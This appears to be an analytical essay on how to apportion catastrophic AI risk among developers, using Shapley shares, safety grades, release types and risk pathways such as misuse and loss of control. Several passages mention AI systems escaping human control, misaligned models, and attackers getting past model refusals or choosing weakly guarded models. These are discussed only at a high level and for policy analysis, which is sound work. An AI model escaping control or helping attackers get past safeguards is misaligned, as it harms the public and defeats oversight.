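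None of this establishes how much the copying helped. Anthropic believes that Chinese developers' progress depends "in significant part" on what they extract from American models, but it hasn't published an estimate of how much. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the September disclosures don't measure the role of distillation in China's wider AI sector. Counting exchanges wouldn't measure it either, because a thousand well-chosen answers may teach a model more than a million repetitive ones.

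A copy can also lack the source's most dangerous abilities. In July, British and American government evaluators found that Kimi K3's cyber capabilities were significantly below those of other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). So even if Moonshot copied Claude, it would be wrong to assign K3 the same cyber risk as a version of Claude without safeguards.

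### Counting a copied model's risk once

Anthropic warns that models copied without permission are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Whoever makes the copy can add new safeguards, but if these are weak, the copy may be more dangerous than the original.

The copied developer and the copier can both appear responsible for the same risk. For example, Alder is a closed developer whose model carries a risk of 0.05 percent a year. Its rival, Birch, has weaker safeguards and could build a model on its own with a risk of 0.20 percent. Birch instead trains on answers from Alder's model and builds a more capable one with a risk of 0.30 percent. If the risks can be added, the total is 0.35 percent.

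| Rule | Alder, copied (points) | Birch, copier (points) | Sum (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign each model's risk to its developer | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Last-in contribution | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Shapley share | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The last-in contributions add up to 0.10 points too much because both include the risk that the copying added. Without Alder, Birch would have had a weaker model, and without Birch, nobody would have made the copy. The Shapley shares divide those 0.10 points equally.

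An analyst can make the same mistake when combining different kinds of evidence. A list of dangerous models would include the full 0.30 points for Birch's model. If the analyst then adds an estimate of how much Alder accelerates its rivals, they count the effect of the copying twice. The safest method is to list each possible catastrophe once, under the model that would cause it, and then divide that risk among the parties that contributed to the model.

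Each of the three figures for Alder has a different use. When deciding how much to spend on preventing copying, Alder should consider the 0.10 points that copying adds, which it would miss if it counted only its own model's 0.05. A regulator dividing the total risk can use the Shapley shares. A court that holds each developer liable for its own model would use the top row, which would leave Birch with no excuse for weak safeguards.

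Permission affects how much blame each company deserves, but it doesn't change any of these numbers, because Birch's model is equally dangerous whether Birch bought a licence from Alder or used fake accounts. If Alder licensed its model to a rival it knew to be careless, it chose to create the added risk. If Birch deceived Alder, most of the blame for the copying belongs to Birch, though Alder may deserve some if it ignored obvious signs. Anthropic reports that it has built systems to detect such copying, tightened its checks on new accounts and shared technical indicators with other laboratories. Those measures reduce its blame, but they reduce its causal share only if they prevent some copying.

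### Whether responsibility for a method fades

Almost every large language model is based on the transformer, a neural network design that eight researchers, most of them at Google, published in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). If a criminal misuses an open model today, one could trace the harm back to whoever modified the model, then to whoever released it, and finally to those researchers.

A contributor's Shapley share doesn't shrink with distance from the harm. If the harm needed the transformer, published in 2017, as well as the releaser, the modifier and the misuser, each of the four has a quarter. Adding earlier contributors, such as the inventors of the graphics chip, would reduce every share further, just as counting suppliers does.

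A published method can speed up AI progress, but its share of the risk falls over time only if the field would have caught up without it. Other researchers would probably have found the transformer, or something as good, without Google's paper. Suppose the paper brought the whole field forward by a year, and the yearly risk from AI is now 2 percent, up from 1 percent a year ago. If the field is still a year ahead of where it would have been, the paper accounts for 1 percentage point of this year's risk. But if progress has since come to depend more on the supply of chips, the field might be only a month behind without the paper, and the paper would then account for about 0.08 points.

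Old and new methods also differ in how well their creators could foresee misuse. The 2017 researchers tested their design mainly on translating English into German and French, and could hardly have predicted AI systems that break into computer networks. A team that publishes a way to remove safeguards from current models knows what people will use it for. Under Hilbert's approach, that team would bear much more responsibility, even if both papers were equally necessary to the same attack.

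Hilbert describes an American lawsuit over a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot made by Character Technologies. Google had no direct part in deploying the chatbot, but it remained a defendant because it had allegedly contributed foundational technology while knowing the risks. The case suggests that distance from the final product doesn't by itself protect a company, though the allegation of knowledge makes it very different from a claim based only on the 2017 paper.

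A practical rule is to treat methods that everyone already knows as background, and to count a new publication when a developer is deciding whether to make it. Charging Google for the transformer in 2026 cannot make it secret again, but a developer can still keep a new method private. Moonshot had already published two changes to the transformer design when it released Kimi K3. It says that these changes and other improvements made training about 2.5 times as efficient as it was for its previous model. If other developers could get the same gain, the publications might lead to many models being built sooner, including by developers with weaker safeguards than Moonshot's. The effect would be smaller if those developers were about to make similar discoveries themselves.

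### The benefits of openness

Openness also has large benefits. Tse and colleagues mention independent checks of a developer's claims, research that requires access to a model's internals, and versions for languages that large companies neglect. Hospitals and other organisations can run an open model on their own computers without sending private data to a supplier. China's commerce ministry cites nearly 200 American start-ups that asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models. The start-ups have a commercial interest in cheap models, but their request is evidence that the models are useful.

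Some of these benefits reduce the chance of a catastrophe, so they belong in the calculation of a developer's share. Defenders can use an open model to find flaws in their own networks, and Hilbert notes that open models can help when closed ones refuse a request for safety reasons. If a release adds 0.30 points of risk through attackers and removes 0.10 points through better defences, it adds 0.20 points overall.

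Other benefits don't change the probability of a catastrophe. A cheap model that helps farmers identify crop diseases may be very valuable, but it doesn't make a biological attack less likely. Subtracting its value from the developer's share would require putting a price on catastrophic risk and would make a dangerous but popular model look safe. A regulator can weigh that value when deciding whether to allow the release and still record the full 0.20 points as the developer's addition to the risk.

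## Safety practices and whether a share can be negative

Equally capable models can carry different risks because some have open weights and because their safeguards differ. In the earlier example of four equally used models, the company with the worst filters accounted for 86 percent of the dangerous attempts that got through, although a measure based on users would assign it a quarter.

### Ways to count safeguards

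An analyst can treat safeguards as a multiplier, the fraction of the danger that remains after they have done their work. Anthropic's August risk report does this for misaligned models, according to thezvi. It breaks each source of risk into factors:

risk = probability that the problem occurs × harm expected if it does × fraction of that harm left unmitigated

thezvi accepts the equation as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure its terms. The unmitigated fraction is hardest to measure when safeguards are good. A filter that stops 51 of 100 attempts instead of 50 lowers the risk by only 2 percent, but one that stops 99 instead of 98 halves it. In a test with 100 attacks, the two stronger filters would let through about one and two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

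Another option is to keep safety as a separate score, next to the figures for computing power or users. This suits critics who want to compare a large company's conduct with a small one's. It doesn't help a regulator divide the total risk among developers, because a grade such as C isn't an amount of risk.

A regulator could also assign no share to a company that meets a safety standard. That would give companies a strong reason to comply, but it would leave some of the risk unassigned. If three companies each still pose a risk of 0.1 percent a year after meeting the standard, each has a share of zero and nobody is held responsible for the remaining 0.3 percent. Anthropic (2026) opposes the legal equivalent, proposing in its *Advanced AI Framework* that complying with federal rules should not by itself protect a developer from liability under state law.

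### What the published grades measure

The research non-profit SaferAI grades companies' written safety commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* assesses twelve companies on 65 criteria, giving equal weight to identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. On each criterion, a framework scores 0 percent if it doesn't mention the practice, 50 if it covers it moderately well and 100 if it meets the highest standard. A statement that the company "may" do something scores lower than a firm commitment. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it will tolerate. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would reach 54 percent, three times the median.

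The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers conduct as well as documents. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence collected up to June 3, 2026. The 37 indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Each reviewer chose how to weight the indicators within a domain. The institute averaged their grades and gave the six domains equal weight.

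| Company | Written framework (%) | Index score (A+ = 4.3) | Index grade, summer 2026 | Index grade, winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33 | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 21 | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | None published | 0.88 | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | None published | 0.87 | D− | D− |
| xAI | 16 | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | None published | 0.47 | F | D |
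| Mistral | None published | 0.33 | F | Not graded |

Meta and Google DeepMind rank in opposite order on the two assessments. Meta scores slightly higher on the framework assessment because its framework describes specific threats and makes firmer commitments, while the wording of Google DeepMind's leaves more to the company's discretion. Google DeepMind scores well ahead on the index, which also counts testing, research and openness.

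Both sets of grades have serious limits. SaferAI checks whether a commitment is present, not whether it is good, so a company can score well with a danger threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The index relies mainly on public information that the institute can't verify, and it leaves out how well companies protect their models from theft because they rarely reveal this. It also weights its domains equally, which is a poor fit for catastrophic risk because Anthropic's B+ for sharing information counts as much as its D+ for existential safety, where no company scored higher.

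These grades can't serve as multipliers, because they can be converted into risk in more than one way and the index gives no reason to prefer one. Anthropic's index score is eight times Mistral's, so comparing scores would suggest that Mistral's practices leave eight times as much of the danger in place. Comparing how far each company falls short of the top grade of 4.3 would suggest only 2.4 times as much. The grades also don't account for how capable the models are.

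Tests of the models themselves come closer to measuring the unmitigated fraction. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers similar harmless ones, so a model can't score well by refusing everything. One of its five tests uses common tricks for getting past refusals. The testers run open-weight models without outside filters, as an attacker could. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a separate tracker that found large differences in how models behave as agents, with open-weight models doing worst. Refusal rates are useful evidence about misuse, but they are weak evidence about whether a developer could lose control of its own system.

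### Promises that change without notice

A grade for a written policy also goes out of date when the company rewrites the policy. SaferAI's grade of 34 percent for Anthropic applies to version 2.2 of the policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

Readers may not notice such changes. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared successive versions of companies' safety frameworks and checked whether each company's own account of the revision identified every material change. Zhu found 392 material changes across the eight revisions that had such an account. The accounts omitted 30 percent of these changes. For another 34 percent, they named only the general subject or left out the direction of the change. Zhu's strict definition counts both groups as undisclosed, for a total of 64 percent. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

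Of 306 changes to companies' existing commitments, 75 percent weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies also disclosed weakened commitments less often than strengthened ones. On the strict definition, they did not disclose 70 percent of the weakenings and 52 percent of the strengthenings. Google DeepMind, for instance, once gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace of AI research as an example of acceleration that would cross one of its thresholds. The new version refers only to acceleration from "historical rates", although the company's announcement described its thresholds as "sharpened".

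Zhu doesn't claim that companies hid the changes on purpose. The counts depend on judgement. Claude models helped with the first round of coding and carried out the reliability checks, and no other person coded the changes independently. The coders disagreed most about whether an account had fully or only partly announced a change, so the 30 percent figure is more reliable than the 64 percent one. The counts also give a small change of wording the same weight as the loss of a major safeguard. Even if a framework loses three quarters of its changed commitments on paper, the company's daily practice may be the same as before.

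A developer's practice can also be worse than its policy. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months at Anthropic, which had the best grade in both assessments. According to thezvi, about 50,000 people were involved, and the filters were off because their traffic was labeled for internal use. Anthropic worried most that similar mistakes might exist elsewhere.

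A small gap in a company's safeguards can greatly increase risk. Suppose its filters stop 99 percent of the dangerous attempts they screen, but 2 percent of attempts take a route that has no filters. Out of 10,000 attempts, 298 get through, compared with 100 if every route were filtered, so the risk is about three times what the company's policy implies. Outside auditors could look for such gaps. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside auditors.

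### A careful third developer

If safety practices differ enough, a company might lower the total risk by developing AI itself. Suppose someone is certain to build a decisive AI system, and the first one built settles the outcome for everyone. If the only developers are two careless ones, each with a 90 percent chance of failing to make its system safe, the risk is 90 percent. If a careful developer with a 30 percent chance of failing joins them, and all three are equally likely to finish first, the risk falls to the average of 90, 90 and 30, which is 70 percent.

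The careful developer's last-in contribution is therefore −20 points. Its Shapley share is the average of its contributions when it joins first, second and last. If it joins first, it adds 30 points, because there was no risk before. If it joins second, it lowers the risk from 90 to 60 percent, and if it joins last, it lowers the risk from 90 to 70 percent. The average of +30, −30 and −20 is about −7, so its Shapley share is about −7 points.

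| Rule | Each careless developer (points) | Careful developer (points) | Sum (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk from the developer's own system | 30 | 10 | 70 |
| Last-in contribution | 10 | −20 | 0 |
| Shapley share | 38.3 | −6.7 | 70 |

The careful developer's own system still causes the catastrophe in 10 percent of cases. Its share is negative because it displaces more dangerous systems, reducing their part of the risk from 90 percentage points to 60. A regulator that charged companies by their Shapley shares would have to pay this developer. Charging by last-in contributions would be even stranger, because the charges and payments would cancel out and raise nothing from an industry with a 70 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

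Now suppose that, without the careful developer, the two careless ones would work more slowly and fail 60 percent of the time. The careful developer's entry starts a race, which raises their failure rate to 90 percent. The total risk then rises from 60 to 70 percent, so the careful developer's last-in contribution is +10 points. If a single careless developer would also fail 60 percent of the time alone and 90 percent of the time against the careful one, the careful developer's Shapley share is about +13 points.

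In both cases, once all three companies are at work, the failure rates are 90, 90 and 30 percent and the total risk is 70 percent. The cases differ only in what the other two companies would have done without the careful developer, so no test of today's models, however accurate, can show whether that developer's entry helped.

The careful developer lowers the risk only if its effect on the others is small enough. Where p is the chance that it finishes first, the condition is:

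rise in the others' failure rate < p / (1 − p) × (their failure rate without it − its own failure rate)

Suppose the careful developer's chance of finishing first, p, is one third, its failure rate is 30 percent, and the others' rate is 60 percent before it enters. Its entry then does harm only if it raises the others' rate by more than 15 points. In the example, the rate rises by 30 points. If the careful developer had only a 1 in 10 chance of finishing first, the limit would be about 3 points. This supports the argument that a careful company needs to be near the front to do much good. But in the race models, close competitors put the most pressure on one another, so a company near the front is also more likely to push the others' rate past the limit.

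The calculation also assumes that somebody would build the system anyway. Suppose the careful developer always finishes first, so the risk is 30 percent if it takes part. If it doesn't take part, the risk is 90 percent multiplied by the chance that someone else builds the system. Its participation lowers the risk only if that chance is greater than one in three.

A careful company's presence does not reduce every kind of risk that its rivals pose. Terrorists who want help with a weapon, for example, will avoid a model with good filters and use one without them. If two careless companies each pose a 1 percent risk of a misuse catastrophe and a careful one poses 0.1 percent, the careful company's arrival raises the total from about 2 percent to about 2.1 percent. Being safer than its rivals is therefore not enough to make its share negative, but the share can be negative if the company helps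 defenders or persuades its rivals to improve their safeguards.

### Anthropic's case for taking part

Anthropic argues that it does both. Its scaling policy starts from the total risk because, in Anthropic's words, "what matters is the risk to the ecosystem as a whole". Its February risk report gives examples of safety practices that it has made easy enough for competitors to copy. Anthropic argues that a company outside the frontier could only theorise about such practices. They include methods for training and auditing models, which it says are now widely used, and published techniques for resisting misuse and theft. Anthropic also cites its support for California's transparency law as an example of its work with governments.

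A more concrete example is Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude Mythos Preview while selected defenders used it. The University of Maryland paper *The Deferral Trap* says that in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page account of the model, which it had no plan to release to the public. If another company had first built a model with the same abilities and sold it to everyone, defenders would have had less time to prepare.

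Some of the other benefits don't belong in the calculation. Anthropic gives non-profits discounts of 70 to 75 percent and helps scientists search the research literature. These may do a lot of good, but they don't make a catastrophe less likely.

Critics doubt that the benefits outweigh the harm from pushing capabilities forward. thezvi finds some merit in several of Anthropic's claims but thinks its record falls far short of what people had hoped for. Others question Anthropic's assumption that rivals will keep going at full speed. In August, while OpenAI was slowing a model's release because of its possible cyber abilities, a critic quoted by Axios worried that Anthropic would pull ahead by continuing to advance internally. The episode is weak evidence that OpenAI would have waited, because a company can slow a release without slowing development.

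Anthropic's cost-benefit conclusion depends on its finding that its own risks are low, which outsiders have also questioned. METR (2026) judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR thought a survey of how people used the model provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and wording. It also thought the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. In its later review, METR agreed that the risks from the company's mid-July models were low. But Anthropic raised its own estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" between February and August.

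### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The claim that good practices spread is the easiest to check, and the evidence so far is mixed. Eleven other companies have published safety frameworks since Anthropic published its first in 2023. Meta's came about 17 months after Anthropic's. But most of the eleven published theirs only after a 2024 summit in Seoul, where companies promised governments they would, so Anthropic's example may not have been the main cause.

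Companies have been slow to copy one another's best ideas. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Anthropic scores 75 percent on having an executive responsible for risk, but the median company scores zero. If competition were raising everyone's standards, the median framework should score much closer to the 54 percent that existing practices would allow. Of the eight companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in both the winter and summer editions of its index, four got worse, three stayed the same and only Meta improved. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement.

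This is evidence against a strong race to the top, but Anthropic may still have had some good influence, since its rivals might have been even less careful without it. The timing of particular safeguards would be better evidence. If competitors adopted a filter or a security measure soon after Anthropic published it, and internal records showed they had previously rejected it as too expensive, that would support the claim that Anthropic makes safety cheaper.

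Evidence about speed matters at least as much. Rivals' budgets, investor presentations and training schedules from just before and after a major Claude release could show how many months the rivals gained, or how much safety testing they cut. Outsiders would also need to know whether rivals would slow down if Anthropic did. By the institute's account, Anthropic and OpenAI within days of each other endorsed the option of slowing or pausing, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has expressed support too. But each would stop only if the others stopped at the same time, under terms everyone could verify. The critics have not shown that any rival would follow a company that stopped alone.

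### Whether one risk can cancel another

In the first version of the example, the careful developer imposes 10 points of risk with its own system and removes 30 points from the others' part, so its net effect on the total risk is −20 points. Whether the developer is entitled to impose the 10 points is a separate question.

A developer's benefits can help to justify the risk it creates only if it could not have provided them without that risk. The virus laboratory with a 1 percent monthly chance of starting a pandemic could pay for better locks at a second laboratory. The total risk might fall, but the first laboratory would still have no excuse for its own poor security, because it could have fixed both. But in the example, the careful developer can remove the 30 points only by building a system that sometimes fails. Anthropic's benefits are of both kinds. It needed a very capable model to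 give defenders early access to one, but it could support a safety law or publish an auditing tool without training the next frontier model.

It also matters who bears the risk. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, lowering the total from 90 to 70 percent improves every person's chances, so nobody can complain that the company made them less safe. People can still object that a private company made the choice for them. In a smaller catastrophe, the people who die because of the careful company's model may not be the people it protected from its rivals' models, so the lower total is a weaker response to their complaint.

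A company is also a poor judge of how much risk it removes. It can test its own model to estimate the risk it imposes, but to estimate the risk it removes, it has to guess what its competitors would have done, and it earns money if the guess is favourable. A regulator could charge the company for all the risk it imposes and give credit only for reductions that outsiders can confirm, such as software flaws repaired before attackers could use them. If the careful developer imposes 10 points of risk and can prove only 4 of the 30 points it claims to remove, it would pay for 6.

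## How the route to catastrophe changes the shares

A company's share of the risk depends on the route to catastrophe, because the companies' individual risks combine differently on each route. For example, a careful developer that builds the first decisive AI system may lower the risk of losing control of AI, but it does little to stop a terrorist who can use a rival's unprotected model.

### Three ways individual risks combine

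Risks add up when harm follows exposure. Each use of a model carries some chance of an accident, and one company's accidents do not prevent another's. If the chances are small and independent:

total risk = the sum, over all developers, of (amount of use × chance of harm per use)

A developer that doubles its use doubles its contribution, whatever its rivals do. Adding contributions together is less accurate when systems can fail for the same reason, as in the earlier example of a shared flaw. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research on AI safety and AI ethics, found that only six papers linking the two fields discuss whether individually safe systems are safe together.

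When a misuser can choose among models, the least guarded capable model dominates. If attackers know all the models and can switch freely:

total risk = number of attackers × highest failure rate of any capable model's safeguards × chance that an attacker with help causes a catastrophe

Suppose that one model answers 1 percent of dangerous requests and an equally capable one answers 50 percent. Attackers will use the second model. Cutting the first model's rate to 0.1 percent doesn't change the risk, while cutting the second's to 25 percent halves it. This applies only to capable models, because a model that isn't capable enough to help an attacker adds no risk even if it answers every request.

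When one system settles the outcome for everyone, the first arrival decides:

total risk = the sum, over all developers, of (chance of being first × chance that its system fails)

A company that is sure to finish second contributes nothing directly, though it may still push the leader to hurry.

### Which rule fits which route

| Route | How the developers' risks combine | What a share mostly depends on |
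|---|---|---|
| Accidents in ordinary use | They add up | Use and failure rate |
| Biological and cyber misuse | The least guarded capable model dominates | Access to a capable model without working safeguards |
| Loss of control with limited damage | They add up | Advanced systems in operation and how well the developer contains them |
| Loss of control to a decisive system | The first arrival decides | Chance of being first and failure rate |
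| Automated AI research | The first arrival decides, if a lead feeds itself | Speed of progress inside the company |
| Slow structural harm | They roughly add up, over years | Use, as a weak guide |

The rule for misuse holds only to the extent that attackers choose between models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a study by the research group FAR.AI, found that testers could break some companies' safeguards quickly and cheaply but not others', and warns that terrorists could shop around for a weakly guarded model. Safeguards also varied by subject, so the least guarded model for cyberattacks may not be the least guarded for biology.

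Some attackers already use several models. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that OpenAI banned a cluster of Chinese-language accounts whose operators had used ChatGPT to research phishing tools they wanted to run on DeepSeek. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) says attackers may turn to different models at different points in their work. If an attack needs two models, their developers have equal Shapley shares of the models' contribution to it, even if one has much better safeguards.

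It is harder to tell whether unguarded models are capable enough. In early 2026, Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026) found that the models criminals ran on their own computers still underperformed, and that commercial models remained more productive even for people with openly malicious aims. By June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open models had made the dispute about restricting Claude Mythos Preview moot. The release of GLM-5.3 later that year strengthened Uren's argument with respect to cyberattacks.

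Guarded developers still have some share of the misuse risk. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks and biological misuse. A company may also be less guarded than it believes. The Next Web reported, for example, that Anthropic's filtering of contractors' chats lapsed for eleven months. Attackers may also be able to study open-weight models to find flaws in similar closed models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

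How companies' risks from loss of control combine depends on how much damage one escaped system could do. If it could do only limited damage, such as disabling a cloud company's servers, several companies' systems could escape in the same year and the risks would add up. If it could end human control altogether, only the first escape would matter.

Automated AI research favours the company that achieves it first, because its lead could grow by itself. In the August risk report quoted by thezvi, Anthropic considers a case in which AI speeds up its own development and effective scale, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms, grows by a factor of between a thousand and ten billion in a year. At those rates, a one-month lead would amount to a factor of between 1.8 and 6.8 in effective scale, compared with 1.2 at ninefold growth a year, Anthropic's illustration of ordinary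 progress. The same gap between two companies could therefore matter much more once AI does most of the research.

Anterola and colleagues do not model how automated research would cause harm, because it has no precedent. They instead propose a warning threshold, which a company crosses if its AI progress is at least five times faster than its past trend for at least three months. They estimate that Claude Mythos Preview represented progress at about 2.7 times Anthropic's earlier pace. This measure could help show which company is gaining a lead over the others, but it lags because it records progress made before the new model was available to help. A company could also hide an acceleration by postponing a release.

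None of the rules works well for slow structural harm, such as institutions gradually losing the ability to work without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) defines a risk as a sequence of events that leads to harm. It does not claim that this works for diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects, such as disruption of the labour market. Such harm has no single triggering event to count, so dividing it among developers by use gives only a rough estimate of each one's share.

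### A model of expected harm from misuse

Anterola and colleagues adapted the method of Murray and colleagues to compare companies' safety thresholds. For each type of attack:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

They add up the types of attack, subtract the harm that would have happened without AI, and multiply the result by a number that depends on how the developer releases the model:

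harm from AI = release multiplier × the sum, over types of attack, of (expected harm with AI − expected harm without AI)

For ransomware attacks on large companies, for example, the researchers assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI, of which half succeed and cost $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. They assume a model like Mythos Preview brings 5,000 more attempts, of which 60 percent succeed, adding $12 billion. Across ten types of attack, the added cost is $67.9 billion a year. Nearly three quarters of it comes from less skilled crimes, such as phishing.

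This calculation counts only the extra attempts, so it omits part of the formula. If AI also raised the success rate of the original 50,000 attempts from 50 to 60 percent, those attacks would cost another $20 billion.

| Who has access to the model | Release multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with the weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through a public connection | 1 | $67.9 billion |
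| Anyone, through a connection with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The multiplier for vetted customers rises with the attacker's skill, because a government's hackers can pose as a legitimate business more easily than a petty criminal can.

All the release multipliers are the researchers' own assumptions, as are the numbers of attempts and most of the success rates. The model uses outside evidence in two places. The researchers chose the figures for the ten types of attack so that they add up to an estimate of what cybercrime costs the world, which is about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The 60 percent success rate for ransomware comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on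 a company's network in 6 of 10 attempts. When the researchers instead multiplied estimates for each phase of an attack, they got 8.4 percent, and they do not resolve this sevenfold difference.

The model also assumes that AI does not help defenders. If better defences cancelled three quarters of the added harm from less skilled crimes, the total for public access would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion. Anterola and colleagues make a strong claim only about public access, which adds more than $1 billion of harm a year across the whole range of cybercrime estimates. The ranking of release types is more believable than the size of the gaps between them.

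The release multiplier does not give a developer's share of the risk. Suppose one company publishes the weights of a model and another offers an equally capable one to the public. Comparing their multipliers would assign two thirds of the risk to the open developer, but attackers who can choose freely might use the open model almost every time. Adding the two estimates to get $203.7 billion would count many of the same criminals twice. To calculate shares, an analyst should estimate the total number of attempts once and then work out which model each attacker would use.

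A single multiplier for open weights also leaves out differences between attackers. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups, because these models are hard to run and retrain. The right multiplier might therefore be well above 2 for an organised group and below 1 for a novice who cannot get the model to run.

### Why the biological evidence is too thin

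Anterola and colleagues use the same formula for biological weapons but do not fill in the numbers. Researchers can correct estimates of cybercrime using records of break-ins and losses. Experts can also estimate how many sophisticated biological attacks people will attempt, how often they will succeed and how many people they will harm, but such attacks are so rare that there are no events to check these estimates against.

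The model divides a biological attack into six stages, from planning through acquiring and preparing the agent to delivering it and avoiding detection. The attacker must complete every stage, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Language models help most with planning, while several later stages depend on materials and practical skill. Suppose a novice has a 20 percent chance of producing a workable plan and a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing all the later stages. Help with planning could then raise the overall chance from 0.02 percent to at most 0.1 percent.

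This limit is less reassuring when an attacker has several ways to complete a stage. If three independent methods each have a 10 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 27 percent. Anterola and colleagues also expect the practical barriers to weaken as biological design software and automated laboratories improve.

Anterola and colleagues found no test that covers the whole chain, can still measure improvement, and has been checked across companies. Anthropic's trials with experts came closest to covering the chain. Participants' written protocols scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, but Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The samples were small, and outsiders cannot repeat the trials. Anterola and colleagues therefore list the missing evidence, above all expert estimates for each stage,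 instead of proposing a threshold.

### Four developers

An invented example shows how much each developer's share of the risk depends on the pathway to catastrophe. Developers A and B run frontier models internally. C publishes the weights of a model capable enough to help an attacker, and D sells access to models some way behind the frontier. Failure rates are given relative to C's, and A's safeguards fail a tenth as often as C's.

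| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of computing power (%) | 35 | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| Share of use (%) | 20 | 60 | 5 | 15 |
| Relative failure rate | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Share of accident risk (%) | 9 | 51 | 21 | 19 |
| Share of misuse risk (%) | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 100 | Almost 0 |
| Share of loss-of-control risk (%) | 54 | 46 | 0 | 0 |

For accidents, each developer's risk is its use multiplied by its failure rate. This is 2 for A, 12 for B, 5 for C and 4.5 for D, for a total of 23.5. B has about half the risk despite its good safeguards, because it has most of the users.

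If attackers used whichever model they already had, misuse risk would be divided in the same way, and C's share would be 21 percent. But most attackers can choose which model to use. Suppose 90 out of 100 use C's model, which always helps them, and the other 10 know only B's, which helps a fifth of the time. Then 92 attackers get help, 90 of them from C's model, so C has 98 percent of the misuse risk. C's share would be smaller without the conditions that Williams and colleagues set out, such as easy switching between models.

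These misuse shares are based on whose model the attackers use. If C disappeared, attackers who choose freely would move to D, the next least guarded developer. If D's model is capable enough, the misuse risk would then fall by only 70 percent, which is C's last-in contribution. If A's and B's models are capable enough too, the Shapley shares are about 81 percent for C, 11 percent for D, 6 percent for B and 2.5 percent for A.

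Only A and B could lose control of a frontier system, and dividing that risk in proportion to their computing power gives A 54 percent and B 46 percent. D has as much computing power as B but no share, because it does not use its chips to run frontier models. Multiplying computing power by the filters' failure rates would reverse the order, giving A 37 percent and B 63 percent. That calculation would be right only if companies with better filters were also better at containing their own systems, which tests of filters cannot show.

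Slow structural harm could produce another ranking. Suppose institutions stop working properly once AI makes more than 70 percent of their routine decisions, and the four developers' models now make 80 percent, divided in proportion to use. If nobody took over the removed developer's work, removing A, B or D would bring the total below 70 percent, but removing C would not. A, B and D would each have a third of the risk, although B's models make four times as many decisions as D's.

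### One overall share needs weights

To combine these results, one has to estimate how much of the aggregate risk comes from each pathway:

overall share of i = the sum, over all pathways, of (pathway's part of the aggregate risk × i's share of that pathway)

The table shows three sets of weights for the four developers. It leaves out structural harm and, for simplicity, assigns all the misuse risk to C.

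| Accidents, misuse and loss of control as parts of the total (%) | A (%) | B (%) | C (%) | D (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 15 and 5 | 10 | 43 | 32 | 15 |
| 5, 80 and 15 | 9 | 9 | 81 | 1 |
| 5, 15 and 80 | 44 | 39 | 16 | 1 |

B, C and A each have the largest share of the risk under one set of weights, although nothing about the companies has changed. Two experts could therefore accept every figure in the first table and still name different companies as the main source of danger, because they weight the pathways differently.

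Equal weights would put C first with about 40 percent, but they rest on a judgement that the three kinds of catastrophe are equally likely. Leaving a pathway out is also a judgement, because it gives that pathway a weight of zero. A developer has a reason to prefer weights that emphasise its rivals' main pathway, so anyone who publishes an overall share should publish the weights with it.

The weights are very uncertain. Anthropic writes that it has no consensus on how likely the dangers of automated research are, and METR did not find Anthropic's February assessment of its own models persuasive.

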